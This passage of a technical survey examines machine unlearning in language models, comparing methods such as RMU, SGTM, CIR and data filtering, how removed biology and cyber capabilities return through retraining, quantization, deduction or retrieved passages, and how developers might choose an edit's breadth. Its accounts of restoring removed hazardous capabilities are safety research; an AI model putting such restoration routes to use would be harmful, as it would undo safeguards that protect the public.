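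By a rough estimate, the RMU and Adaptive-RMU models regained practically all the accuracy they had lost. Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 55.1% of its original value and left the model at about chance, so the original model must have scored roughly 0.56. RMU's 48.4% drop was therefore about 0.27, and Adaptive-RMU's 53.9% drop was about 0.30.

Ataee and Triantafillou also found that the more a method had shifted the model's sensitivity on forget text, the more accuracy returned (a rank correlation of 0.65). Some correlation was to be expected, because a method that removes more leaves more to regain, and the three methods that changed nothing are near zero on both measures. The result therefore may not mean that large internal changes are easy to reverse.

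A developer can check whether a model resists relearning only because it is broken by comparing it with one that is equally weak in general. Shilov and colleagues did this for SGTM, which had left their model slightly worse at general subjects than filtering did. They stopped training the filtered models early, when their general loss matched the SGTM model's, and then taught biology to all of them. In the later stages, the SGTM model relearned biology at about the same rate as the weakly filtered model, whose filter had removed only the biology articles. SGTM's resistance to relearning therefore seems to be real, but no greater than that of weak filtering.

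### How much text it takes to relearn biology

The same researchers measured how much biology text each of their Wikipedia models needed before it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. They trained all the weights on an equal mixture of biology and other articles. The RMU model caught up after 50 steps (13 million tokens of biology). The weakly filtered model took 325 steps (85 million tokens), and the strictly filtered model and the SGTM model each took 350 (92 million tokens).

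Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the original training set, or about 137 million tokens. The RMU model therefore needed about a tenth as much biology text as the original training set contained. The SGTM model needed about two-thirds as much, which is close to what one would expect if it had to learn most of the subject again. As in the other Wikipedia tests, though, the only evidence is prediction loss in small models.

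*Deep Ignorance* supports the same conclusion at a larger scale. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The models resisted this substantially, more than ten times as much as models treated with methods applied after training.

### Changes that further training undoes first

If retraining restores general concepts before particular facts, an unlearning method that leaves those concepts alone could have longer-lasting effects. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested this by examining the directions in which a model's activations vary. They computed the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP activations on the text to be forgotten. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones for the rest.

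For each component, researchers measured how far unlearning moved the activations and how much of that movement retraining reversed. For example, if unlearning moves the activations from 10 to 2 along one component and retraining brings them back to 9, the recovery is 7/8, or about 88%. Unlearning mainly moved the activations along the dominant components, where recovery often exceeded 90%. Recovery along the minor components was much lower.

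They explain this with an approximate formula for the recovery along component $k$:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that component, $T$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for a dominant component, its recovery is 95%. A component with a hundredth of the variance would have a value of 0.03 and a recovery of 3%, and would need a hundred times as many steps to reach 95%. The formula assumes that the model changes only slightly and that the retraining text has the same dominant components as the forget text.

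Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the mean and the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss acts mainly on the components that remain. The test followed Deeb and Roger's design, in which the model is retrained on 80% of the facts and then tested on the other 20%. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions from WMDP.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU after unlearning |
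|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| CIR with MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from CIR, which also removes common directions, but while computing the weight update. MCU barely helped RMU. Adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy after retraining by a further 3.3 points on biology and 5.6 points on cybersecurity (from 37.2% to 31.6%). The paper's claim that MCU makes unlearning substantially more durable is therefore true mainly when MCU is combined with CIR.

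A control experiment supports this explanation. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random directions or lower-ranked components instead of the dominant ones, cybersecurity accuracy after retraining was about 37%, as with CIR alone. The number of components removed also matters. On biology, removing only two gave 36.7% accuracy, worse than not using MCU at all, while removing between 4 and 32 worked well.

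Sondej and Yang reached a similar conclusion by tracking side effects. In each of 50 unlearning runs, they recorded accuracy on WMDP when the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, then applied the same retraining after the run ended. Retraining brought accuracy back to the recorded level at most, so it usually reversed the forgetting that happened after that point but not the forgetting before it. They found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, as the highest value for which the pattern held, so it may well differ for other models and data. Still, the result suggests that continuing to unlearn after side effects appear produces little lasting forgetting.

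### Which weights moved, and how far

Siddiqui and colleagues argued in 2025 that a removed capability is harder to recover the further unlearning moves the weights from their original values. But random noise also moves weights a long way, and it just breaks the model. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) propose looking at which weights moved.

One argument is that retraining can't change a weight whose input activation is zero on all of the retraining text, because the weight's gradient is then also zero. A change to weights whose inputs are nonzero only on forget text should therefore survive retraining on other text.

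To measure this, the researchers give each weight one score for its importance to the forget data and one for its importance to the retain data:

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r + \epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f + \epsilon}$$

Here $x_j^f$ and $x_j^r$ are the sizes of the incoming activation on forget and retain text, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A weight of 0.5 whose incoming activation is 4 on forget text and 1 on retain text has an $F$ of about 2 and an $R$ of about 0.125. The forget-retain alignment gap (FRAG) is then

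$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

where $D$ contains the square of each weight's change. FRAG is high when unlearning mostly changed weights that matter to the forget data and spared those that matter to the retain data. Computing it requires no retraining.

Chen and colleagues tested FRAG with TOFU, a set of invented biographies, on models with 1 and 3 billion weights. They scored how much of the forgotten text each model could reproduce before and after retraining on both forgotten and retained biographies. Across 30 unlearned models, excluding broken ones, the rank correlation with the amount that returned was −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. Some of these models came from a pruning method that Chen and colleagues built on the same principle as FRAG, which could have strengthened FRAG's correlation. Without those models, the correlation was −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

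FRAG is less useful for comparing ordinary unlearning methods. Of the four methods that spread their changes over many weights, RMU had the highest FRAG and the most returned text in both models. But the differences in FRAG among these four were tiny, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it ranks them only coarsely. FRAG mostly distinguishes methods that prune selected weights from methods that adjust many weights slightly.

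The pruning method lowered a 14-billion-weight Qwen model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and retraining on retained data didn't bring it back up. The same retraining raised the accuracy of the model treated with RMU from 47.9% to 55.2%. But pruning also lowered the MMLU score by 12 points, compared with less than 1 point for RMU, and much of the cybersecurity knowledge remained, since 42.9% is still far above chance.

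### When harmless changes bring a capability back

If the argument about silent weights is right, training on harmless text can also undo a careless edit, because the edit changed weights that the harmless text uses. This happened with RMU. On a scale where a model that never saw the forgotten biographies scores about 0.06, the 1-billion-weight model scored 0.105 after unlearning. It scored 0.412 after further training on retained biographies alone, and 0.742 when that training also included the forgotten biographies.

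A customer who adapts an unlearned model to ordinary work could unintentionally restore part of the removed capability. To check for this in advance, a developer can train the unlearned model on typical customer data and repeat the tests for that capability.

A removed capability can also return without further training. Ataee and Triantafillou cite evidence that quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, and quantization then rounds it to the nearest tenth. Both values round to 0.5, so quantization erases the edit. Methods that change each weight only slightly are the most vulnerable to this.

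### Comparing the restoration tests

Pruning with B-TAP left much of the model's knowledge in place, so further training would likely bring the harmful responses back. Orgad and colleagues largely restored the behaviour by training their pruned models on a few harmful requests with answers. The recovery was incomplete because some answers looked like harmful responses but had no usable content. A score that counts these answers as harmful would overstate how much had returned.

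Another experiment by Orgad and colleagues shows that a small edit can also limit the effects of later training. Training a model to give bad advice in one narrow area, such as medicine, often makes it behave badly on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The researchers pruned weights linked to this effect before the training. The models still learned to give the bad advice, but the bad behaviour spread much less to other subjects. Pruning weights identified using one area often reduced the spread from training in another. Pruning the weights linked to harmful responses did not consistently reduce the spread, so a developer would have to select weights linked to the particular behaviour.

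The following table puts the restoration tests side by side.

| Intervention | Retraining text | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-TAP | A few harmful requests with answers | Harmful responses to other requests | Largely restored, sometimes without usable content |
| Mechanistic Unlearning (fact lookup) | The athletes' true sports | Recall of the removed sports | Less returned than after edits to other components |
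| CIR | 80% of the removed facts | Accuracy on the other 20% | 22.1% to 29.7% on biology, 20.2% to 37.2% on cybersecurity |
| RMU, Wikipedia model | Biology mixed with other articles | Text needed to match an ordinary model | 13 million tokens of biology |
| SGTM | The same | The same | 92 million tokens |
| Weak and strict filtering of Wikipedia | The same | The same | 85 and 92 million tokens |
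| Filtering in *Deep Ignorance* | Up to 300 million tokens on biological threats | Hazardous biology knowledge | Over ten times as resistant as methods applied after training |
| Distillation with UNDO, strongest setting | Korean, or multiplication and division | Speed of relearning | About as slow as after retraining on perfectly filtered data |

Only the Wikipedia tests are directly comparable with each other, because they used the same text and the same target. In the CIR test, the retraining text left out the facts in question, so any rise in accuracy suggests that some knowledge of them survived. The Wikipedia text covered the whole subject, so even a model with no remaining knowledge of biology would eventually reach the target. The best possible result is therefore no recovery in the CIR test and slow recovery in the Wikipedia tests.

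B-TAP's test differs from the earlier ones because its harmful examples mainly had to get the model to write harmful answers again, not teach it the facts in them. The result confirms that the facts survived, but Orgad and colleagues never claimed to remove them.

Even so, the methods that kept the target out of most of the weights from the start, or rebuilt the model without it, held up best. CIR is the most promising of the methods that edit an existing model directly. But Sondej and Yang tested it on only 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions, and they estimate that making a model safe would require unlearning far more facts.

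### Deducing a fact that is no longer there

A model that has truly lost a fact may still be able to deduce it from other facts it retains. If A and B together imply C, deleting only C leaves the model with the premises needed to deduce it.

Suppose a model knows six facts about a family:

1. Ana is Ben's mother.
2. Ben is Carla's father.
3. Ana is Eve's grandmother.
4. Eve is Carla's full sister.
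5. Ben is Eve's father.
6. Ana is Carla's grandmother.

A developer wants to remove fact 6. Deleting it isn't enough, because it follows from facts 1 and 2. It also follows from facts 3 and 4, because full sisters have the same grandmothers. Each pair is a sufficient set, so the developer also has to delete at least one fact from each pair.

| Facts deleted, besides 6 | Can the model still deduce fact 6? |
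|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | No |
| 1 and 4 | No |
| 2 and 3 | Yes |
| 2 and 4 | No |

Deleting facts 2 and 3 fails because the model can still deduce fact 2. Ben is Eve's father and Eve is Carla's full sister, so Ben must be Carla's father. The model can then combine this with fact 1 to get the answer. The developer therefore has to check whether the model can deduce the deleted facts from other facts, and then whether it can deduce those other facts too.

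Every successful choice also removes two facts that were harmless on their own. Achieving the goal therefore requires some damage, even with a perfectly precise editing method. The developer can only choose the premises whose loss does the least harm.

In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yadav and colleagues used the term "deep unlearning" for removing a fact so that it can't be deduced from the facts that remain. They tested existing methods on a collection of invented family relations and biographies, with rules for deducing one relation from others. Even when the target was a single fact, the methods either left it deducible or removed many unrelated facts.

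A model can deduce at most what follows logically from the facts it has learned, and in practice it may deduce less. A small model may have learned that Ana is Ben's mother and that Ben is Carla's father but fail to name Carla's grandmother. A more capable model, or the same model with room to write out its reasoning, may succeed. A test that allows only an immediate answer can therefore miss a capability that returns through deduction.

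The family example has only a few rules, but in a science, general principles imply many particular results, and no one can list every way to deduce a given result. The general principles are also the part of the subject that a developer most wants to keep. Removing a whole field would block more of these deductions than removing single facts, but it would also remove many useful principles.

### Information in the prompt or from a search

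A model that lacks certain knowledge may still be able to use it when it appears in the prompt, for example when a search tool retrieves it. O'Brien and colleagues found this with the hazardous knowledge their filtered models lacked, and Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models trained with SGTM.

This limit is hard to overcome by filtering more text. Understanding a passage on virology takes mostly the same skills as understanding any other technical passage, so a filter broad enough to remove that ability would probably ruin the model for scientific work in general.

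The remaining protection depends on how hard the information is to find. If a fact is in any textbook, removing it from a model with a search tool achieves little. If the details are scattered over many papers, the user or the model has to know what to look for and which sources to trust, and a model without background knowledge may be worse at both. Testing the model without sources doesn't measure this difficulty.

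Unlike filtering, RMU might prevent the model from using a passage in the prompt, because it could scramble the activations on that passage too. The model might then also be unable to use a chapter on ordinary virology that a student pasted in. If this reasoning is right, the two methods have nearly opposite weaknesses, since filtering resists further training better than RMU does but doesn't stop the model from using information in the prompt.

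A developer can test whether supplying the missing information restores a capability by giving the original and edited models the same questions with and without a relevant passage. If the edited model does much worse than the original without the passage but equally well with it, the intervention removed knowledge but not the ability to apply it. Some passages should spread the answer over several paragraphs, because copying a single sentence takes very little skill. The test can use harmless subjects close to the target, so that nobody has to assemble hazardous text.

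### General skill: the case of cybersecurity

Some capabilities depend more on skill than on facts, and ordinary training keeps improving that skill. In cybersecurity, for example, a model that gets better at writing and checking programs will also get better at noticing their weaknesses, even if no one trains it to attack computers.

Anthropic said that it tried to reduce the cyber capabilities of its model Claude Opus 4.7 more than the model's other abilities during training. It also said that it did not specifically train Claude Opus 5 for cyber tasks. Neither statement establishes that the capability is absent, because trying to reduce a skill may have little effect and a model can pick up a skill without specific training.

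The statement about Opus 4.7 gives neither the method nor the size of its effect. Measuring the effect would require comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the attempt. How easily the capability could return may depend on the method. If Anthropic withheld data, the resulting gap might last as long as those in the filtering experiments. If it trained the model to perform badly on such tasks, a little further training might restore the skill.

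Evaluators should also separate finding a vulnerability from exploiting it. A reviewer who notices that a program writes past the end of its allotted memory has found a vulnerability through ordinary quality control. Removing the ability to notice such flaws would make the model worse at checking code, and defenders need that ability to repair their own systems. Using the flaw to take control of someone else's computer requires further, more specialised steps. A developer might be able to weaken the model's ability to carry out those steps with less harm to its useful abilities, although a strong general programmer could probably work out some of them. A single cyber score that combines finding and exploiting could stay the same while one improves and the other declines.

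General skill can also grow after the intervention. If a developer removes an attack skill and then trains the next version to be better at ordinary programming, the skill may return even if the training data contains no text about attacks. A restoration test on the old version can't rule this out, so the developer has to test each new version.

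## How to choose the breadth of an intervention

Filtering a subject out of the training text lasts longer than most edits to a finished model, but it also tends to remove more related knowledge. Many small edits spare that knowledge and are easy to reverse. A developer therefore has to decide how much related knowledge to lose in exchange for more lasting removal. Framing this choice as an optimization problem shows what needs to be measured first.

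### Forgetting gain minus damage

Suppose a developer divides a model's weights into groups and is willing to change at most $B$ weights. A selection $S$ is a set of groups to update, while all other weights stay frozen. The developer fixes the unlearning method, the order of the data and the number of steps, then runs the method to the end. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, state the problem as

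$$\max_{S}\; G(\theta_S) - D(\theta_S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(S) \leq B$$

Here $\theta_S$ is the model at the end of the run, $G$ is the forgetting gain, $D$ is the collateral damage and $c(S)$ is the number of weights in the selection. Trying every selection is infeasible because each needs its own unlearning run, and with 100 equal groups and room for 10 of them, there are about 17 trillion selections.

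The budget limits only the share of the model changed. Pruning with B-TAP showed that even a tiny share can affect many subjects, so it is $D$ that protects useful behaviour. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) uses a similar score in which both terms are fractions. A method gets no credit for just making the model worse at everything. If it halves the model's scores on both the forget and the retain questions, for example, the result is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

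Neither score takes account of whether the capability can return. A developer can add a term for that:

$$J = G - \lambda D - pR$$

$R$ is the part of the forgetting gain that a restoration test reverses, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to each point of damage. The developer's concern for the model's behaviour after further training is $p$, which runs from 0 (only the model as released matters) to 1 (only what remains after retraining matters). Experiments can measure $G$, $D$ and $R$, but $\lambda$ and $p$ depend on who will use the model and who will be able to retrain it.

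### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Localization would be enough to choose which weights to edit if the best ones were always those that store the target. Qian and colleagues tested this by training invented facts into parts of Qwen2.5-7B that they had chosen in advance. Their localization score identified the right part with an AUROC of 0.981. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

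They then unlearned each of 36 targets in two ways, by changing the model's own weights and by training an adapter with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA did better on 35 of the 36. The better intervention matched where the fact was stored for only 17 targets.

That figure is less surprising than it looks. The localization test used 18 pairs, which suggests that the researchers stored half of the facts in each place. If they did, and if one intervention is almost always better, the storage location will match the better intervention about half the time, however accurate the localization is. The experiment shows that accurate localization can be a poor guide to choosing between two kinds of edit. It provides little evidence about whether localization helps in choosing among weights of the same kind, which is what most of the localization dispute is about.

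Qian and colleagues selected weights to edit for each of two unlearning objectives, NPO (negative preference optimization, which treats the answers to be forgotten as ones to avoid) and a simplified version called SimNPO. The two selections were the same size but shared only about a quarter of their weights. If the selection depends this much on the objective, no single set of weights can be the best place to edit a fact.

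Their alternative, the Intervention Score, applies the first-order formula for side effects to one group of weights at a time. For each group $g$, they estimate what the first unlearning step would do if it changed only that group:

$$s(g) = \frac{e_F - \max(e_R, e_P, 0)}{|e_N| + \epsilon}$$

Each group's score is its predicted forgetting, $e_F$, minus its predicted damage, divided by $e_N + \epsilon$. The damage is the larger of $e_R$, the predicted damage on retained data, and $e_P$, the predicted damage on behaviour that the developer especially wants to protect. In the denominator, $e_N$ is the predicted change on neutral text, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A group with predicted forgetting of 0.9, damage of 0.5 and neutral change of 0.4 scores about 1. Another group with values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 scores about 3, so the method picks it first, even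 though it contributes less forgetting.

### Revising the selection during training

The score describes the model before unlearning, and the best weights to select may change during training. Qian and colleagues therefore added a check late in the run. In one set of experiments, they paused after 160 of 200 steps and ran 20 more steps twice from the same point, once with the original selection and once with the lowest-scoring 1% of the selected groups swapped for the best unselected ones. If the swap helped enough, they ran five versions to the end, with 0% to 10% of the groups swapped, and kept the best. The short check added about 10% to the number of training steps, and the full comparison added about 80%.

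In the main test, this revision did better than the fixed selection six times and tied six times. It could hardly have done worse, because the unchanged selection is always one of the five candidates, and the same score is used to choose among them and to measure success. The median gain was only 0.0025, although the mean was 0.165.

The full method beat other ways of choosing weights in 19 of 20 comparisons on a set of invented biographies. Several margins were close to zero, though, and random selection was one of the methods that came closest to it. Random selection did better than seven of the nine other methods, including one that ranked weights by storage. This ranking is only rough because it combines results from separate evaluations, but it is a good reason to include random selection in any comparison.

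On LACUNA, where Boglioni and colleagues had fixed the location of the facts, the method had the higher average in all six comparisons that used NPO or SimNPO. Its advantage was less consistent with gradient difference, the standard objective with one forget term and one retain term. There, all eight rival methods were better at removing cities of birth, and a method based on causal tracing led across the four kinds of private detail combined. When the researchers excluded cities of birth, after seeing the results, their method led by 0.014 on average but lost five of nine runs. Repeating those runs with new random seeds put the rival ahead again. A developer can't assume that a way of choosing weights that works for one objective or kind of fact will work for another.

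The number of weights updated matters too. *Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) tries to remove mathematical skill that a model gained from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The original model solved 45 of 150 test problems. It solved 44 after an update to the 32 top-ranked blocks of weights, 37 after an update to 96, and 39 after an update to 104. Going from 32 blocks to 96 clearly helped, even though the paper concludes that the choice of blocks matters and their number doesn't. The results for 96 and 104 blocks differ by only two problems. A higher learning rate lowered the score further, to 28, but the model also lost 8 of the 190 problems it had still solved on a separate set of 256. A developer can therefore widen an edit or strengthen it, but has to check for damage either way.

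### Comparing methods at equal forgetting

Most published comparisons report whatever each method happens to remove. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) gives results for three methods on Llama-3.1-8B, which initially scored about 50% on both the forget set and the retain set.

| Method | Change on the forget set | Change on the retain set |
|---|---|---|
| KL | −2.0 points | +0.3 points |
| GD | −6.3 points | −1.5 points |
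| NPO | −22.9 points | −15.8 points |

GD removed about four points for each point of damage and NPO only about one and a half, but GD's better ratio may be partly because NPO removed more than three times as much. The last points of forgetting may well do more damage than the first, and the table has no result for GD run until it removed 22.9 points. On another model, Qwen3-8B, all three methods removed 21.7 to 26.8 points and lowered the retain-set score by 11.3 to 24.3 points.

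Developers can compare methods more fairly by saving each model at regular intervals during unlearning and picking versions that have lost the same amount of the target capability. They then measure the damage to adjacent subjects, apply the same retraining to every version and measure the target capability again. The study of mathematical skill instead gave each method the same learning rate and number of steps, which does not ensure that the methods remove the same amount of the capability.

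Xiao and colleagues ran a matched comparison of this kind for minor component unlearning. Among versions with almost the same accuracy after unlearning, adding their method lowered accuracy after retraining from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology, a benefit of about 4 to 6 points. The benefit looks larger in their main cybersecurity results, where retraining raised accuracy by 17.0 points with CIR alone and by 5.7 points with their method added. Comparing those two rises exaggerates the benefit, because the model treated with CIR alone started below the 25% expected from guessing and so had more room to improve. It is therefore better to compare accuracy after retraining than the size of the rise.

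A comparison at equal forgetting also has to measure forgetting on questions that the methods didn't train on. Guo and colleagues' edits based on output tracing looked complete when tested with the original wording but failed on multiple-choice questions, so matching edits on the original wording would have treated a shallow edit as equal to a deep one.

The choice of adjacent subjects can change the ranking in the same way, because damage falls with distance from the forget set. Damage also depends on the forget set used. In *PreUnlearn* (2026), with one model and one method, the relative rise in perplexity was 2.15 times as large for the worst of 100 forget sets as for the mildest. Some subjects were also more easily damaged than others. Comparisons should therefore use the same forget data, and a developer can save effort by estimating the damage that data is likely to cause before running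 any method.

### A selection rule that can return no intervention

Subtracting damage from forgetting lets a large gain pay for any amount of damage. Many developers would rather set a limit, and Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, show how a rule with a limit can work. They studied models that can call outside software, and tried to stop them from proposing harmful calls, such as one that filters out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. Their intervention leaves the weights alone and shifts the activations at one layer while the model runs:

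$$A \leftarrow A + a\,\sigma\,d$$

The vector $d$ is a direction associated with harmful calls, $\sigma$ converts the shift into the model's own units, and $a$ sets its strength. Negative values of $a$ push the model away from harmful calls. The researchers chose the strength on 17 scenarios that they used for nothing else, by this rule:

1. Discard any strength that lowers accuracy on legitimate software tasks by more than 5 percentage points or breaks limits on the quality of the answers.
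2. Among the rest, find the largest improvement, and choose the weakest setting whose improvement is within one standard error of it.
3. If no setting brings an improvement, set $a$ to 0, which means no intervention.

Suppose strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 reduce harmful calls by 10, 19, 20 and 26 points and lower accuracy on legitimate tasks by 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. The first step rules out a strength of 8 because it lowers accuracy too much. If the standard error is 2 points, the second step selects a strength of 2, because its 19-point reduction is within one standard error of the best remaining reduction, 20 points. This step keeps a developer from giving up accuracy for an improvement that may be noise.

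For both Qwen models, the rule selected no intervention against harmful calls because those models made no calls of the relevant kind in any of the 340 responses used to choose the strength. In other models, the damage limit allowed very different amounts of suppression. Harmful calls fell by about 44 points in Llama-3.1-8B and by about 5 points in Ministral-3-8B when Bonás and colleagues applied a direction in the language they had estimated it from. They attribute the small effect in Ministral to the low strength that the rule permitted. On a separate set of legitimate tasks, no intervention lowered scores by more than 2.84 points, so the damage limit also held on new data. However, those tasks were all in English, and only language models judged the harmful calls.

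The limits in a rule can also conflict, leaving no acceptable edit. For a single small step, the developer can check in advance whether a limit of zero damage is achievable, using the formula for the least possible damage in *How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen et al.).

### Three edits with the same score

In an invented example, three edits each lower a model's score on a hazardous subject from 70 to 30, so all three cause the same amount of forgetting. They differ in how much they lower scores on adjacent subjects and in how much of the target capability returns after the same further training.

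| Edit | Target score after the edit | Damage to adjacent subjects | Target score after further training | Points that return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 30 | 1 | 66 | 36 |
| Medium | 30 | 6 | 50 | 20 |
| Broad | 30 | 15 | 36 | 6 |

All three have a forgetting gain of 40. If a point of damage counts as much as a point of forgetting ($\lambda = 1$), their scores are $39 - 36p$, $34 - 20p$ and $25 - 6p$. The narrow edit is best when $p$ is below about 0.31, the medium one between 0.31 and 0.64, and the broad one above that. The next table gives the scores in five situations.

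| Situation | λ | p | Narrow | Medium | Broad | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private weights, nobody retrains the model | 1 | 0 | 39 | 34 | 25 | Narrow |
| Private weights, customers can train their own versions | 1 | 0.5 | 21 | 24 | 22 | Medium |
| The same, with a full model for vetted users | 0.2 | 0.5 | 21.8 | 28.8 | 34 | Broad |
| Released weights | 1 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 19 | Broad |
| Released weights, damage limit of 8 points | 1 | 1 | 3 | 14 | Ruled out | Medium |

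If the developer releases the weights, the broad edit becomes a better choice than the narrow one, because anyone can then retrain the model and only 4 points of the narrow edit's removal would last. A damage limit of 8 points rules out the broad edit, which leaves the medium edit. But retraining raises the medium edit's target score from 30 to 50, halfway back to 70. If the developer also requires the score to stay below 40 after retraining, no edit qualifies. It may then be more sensible to keep the weights private or wait for a model trained on filtered data than to release the model with the medium edit just because the other edits are worse.

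Damage to adjacent subjects matters less if specialists can use a separate full model. The third row assumes that vetted specialists account for 80% of the use of those subjects and move to the full model, so each point of damage counts only a fifth as much. The broad edit then scores better even when customers' retraining has a weight of only 0.5. But the users who account for the other 20% still lose the full 15 points. A developer who set the limit of 8 to protect every user should still reject the broad edit, while one who set it to protect total usefulness could accept it. The full model also keeps the hazardous capability, so this arrangement is only as safe as the vetting and the security of that model's weights.

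In real measurements, ordinary error could change the order of scores as close as the 21, 24 and 22 in the second row. The number of points that return also depends on how much retraining the test includes. If more retraining raised the broad edit's final score from 36 to 55, its score with released weights would fall from 19 to 0.

### Starting narrow or starting broad

A developer can choose the breadth of an intervention in stages. They can start with a narrow edit, test for remaining routes to the capability, and widen the edit each time they find one. Or they can remove a whole area first and then restore the parts that users need.

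The narrow policy does the least damage when it works, and the developer learns something in every round about how the model produces the capability. However, it depends on the tests, because nothing else will reveal a route to the capability that they miss. A set of components that is sufficient to produce the capability may look like the whole mechanism until someone asks the question another way. Repeated rounds on the same questions can also overfit the edit to them, so the developer needs a separate set of questions held back until the end.

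How good the tests have to be depends on the cost of a miss. Suppose a narrow edit costs 1 point of damage, a widened edit costs 6, and there is a 50% chance of a second route. The tests find such a route 80% of the time, and a missed one is as bad as $H$ points of damage. The expected cost of starting narrow is

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times \left[0.8 \times 6 + 0.2 \times (1 + H)\right] = 3 + 0.1H$$

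Suppose that starting broad leaves no routes to the capability and loses 8 points after the developer has restored what users need. Starting narrow is then better only when $H$ is below 50, or below 23 if the tests find the second route half of the time. A developer with good tests can therefore reasonably start narrow when the capability is moderately harmful. If the capability could contribute to mass casualties, starting broad is better given almost any chance that the tests miss a route.

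Errors are also easier to notice under the broad policy. Students who can no longer get help with introductory virology will complain, but people who find that a hazardous capability remains are unlikely to report it, especially if they intend to misuse it. However, restoring useful knowledge after a broad removal may also restore the hazardous capability, as Li and colleagues found when they chose retain text for RMU. The developer should therefore test for that capability after restoring each subject, and stop when the score begins to rise.

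A model that has never seen a subject may also be harder to steer. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that removing all examples of an unwanted behaviour can leave a model with a poorer representation of it, which makes the behaviour harder to control later. Rathi and Radford found the reverse for medical questions, where the token-filtered model learned to refuse more accurately. The effect therefore probably depends on the subject and the method.

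The stage of the intervention often determines how broad it should be. Filtering training data favours a broad filter, because a developer can add the missing text later with a short training run but has to train again from the beginning to widen the filter. After training, the developer of a hosted model can start with a narrow intervention and replace the model with a more broadly modified one if it fails a test. Released weights can't be recalled, so their developer has to widen the intervention as far as necessary before the release.

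### The case for limiting a model's scope

Both policies so far assume that the developer can name the hazard. In *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, Stephen Casper (2023) argued for breadth without this assumption. In his view, a model in a high-stakes setting should know only what its intended use requires. The hardest failures to prevent are those that developers can't trigger or even imagine before release, and a model without the underlying capability can't fail in those ways.

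Casper distinguished blacklisting, which removes named capabilities, from whitelisting, which keeps only what the application needs. Whitelisting is the most extreme form of the broad-first approach. It protects against hazards that nobody listed, but it also prevents any use that wasn't listed. This loss is small for a model that sorts insurance claims and very large for a general assistant, whose value lies largely in answering questions its developer never anticipated. Casper accepted that many systems will need a wide range of abilities.

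He also set demanding conditions for success. Removal should hold up under unusual prompts, in other languages and after further training on a small amount of data. A model stripped of knowledge useful for bioterrorism should still pass a school-level biology exam. It should also be safer than an ordinary model prompted to pretend it lacks that knowledge. This last comparison is easy to run and should be part of choosing any intervention, because an edit that works no better than a prompt doesn't justify any damage to the model.

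The main objection is that most capabilities worth removing are dual-use, meaning that they have both legitimate and harmful uses. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that keeping a model useful often means keeping risky knowledge. The objection implies that, for some capabilities, every edit with a lasting effect does more damage than any reasonable limit allows. That may well be true of finding software vulnerabilities, which defenders also need to do. It is less plausible for the details of a particular weapon, which few legitimate users need. The objection therefore has to be tested separately for each capability, and it often supports choosing a smaller target rather than removing nothing.

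A stronger version of the objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected for anyone to remove a hazardous part cleanly. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that imperfect removal can still be worthwhile, because making a capability harder to recover stops people with limited resources. This reply is good when recovery becomes much harder, but the narrow edit in the example above, with 4 lasting points of removal, would hardly slow anyone down. The reply also doesn't help against a well-funded group that has the weights and the right training data, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge.

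### Combining removal with other safeguards

No edit in the example both lasted and did little damage to the model's other capabilities, but other safeguards can partly make up for an edit's weaknesses. Siddiqui and colleagues sort these safeguards into controls on the training data, changes to the trained model, and controls on the system around it, such as screening requests and restricting access to tools. They argue for combining all three because each has a different weakness. Filtering the training data has to catch nearly every relevant document. Further training can work from a few examples but is often reversible. Screening can stop a model from assembling a dangerous answer out of harmless facts, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

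For a hosted model, good screening may justify a narrower edit. Suppose a screen misses 10% of hazardous requests and the edited model would give useful answers to 20% of them. If the two failures are independent, 2% of hazardous requests get useful answers. If the same unusual phrasing defeats both safeguards, up to 10% could, and the edit would add no protection beyond the screen. So the developer should test the safeguards together, on the requests that the screen misses, before relying on one to compensate for a weakness in the other.

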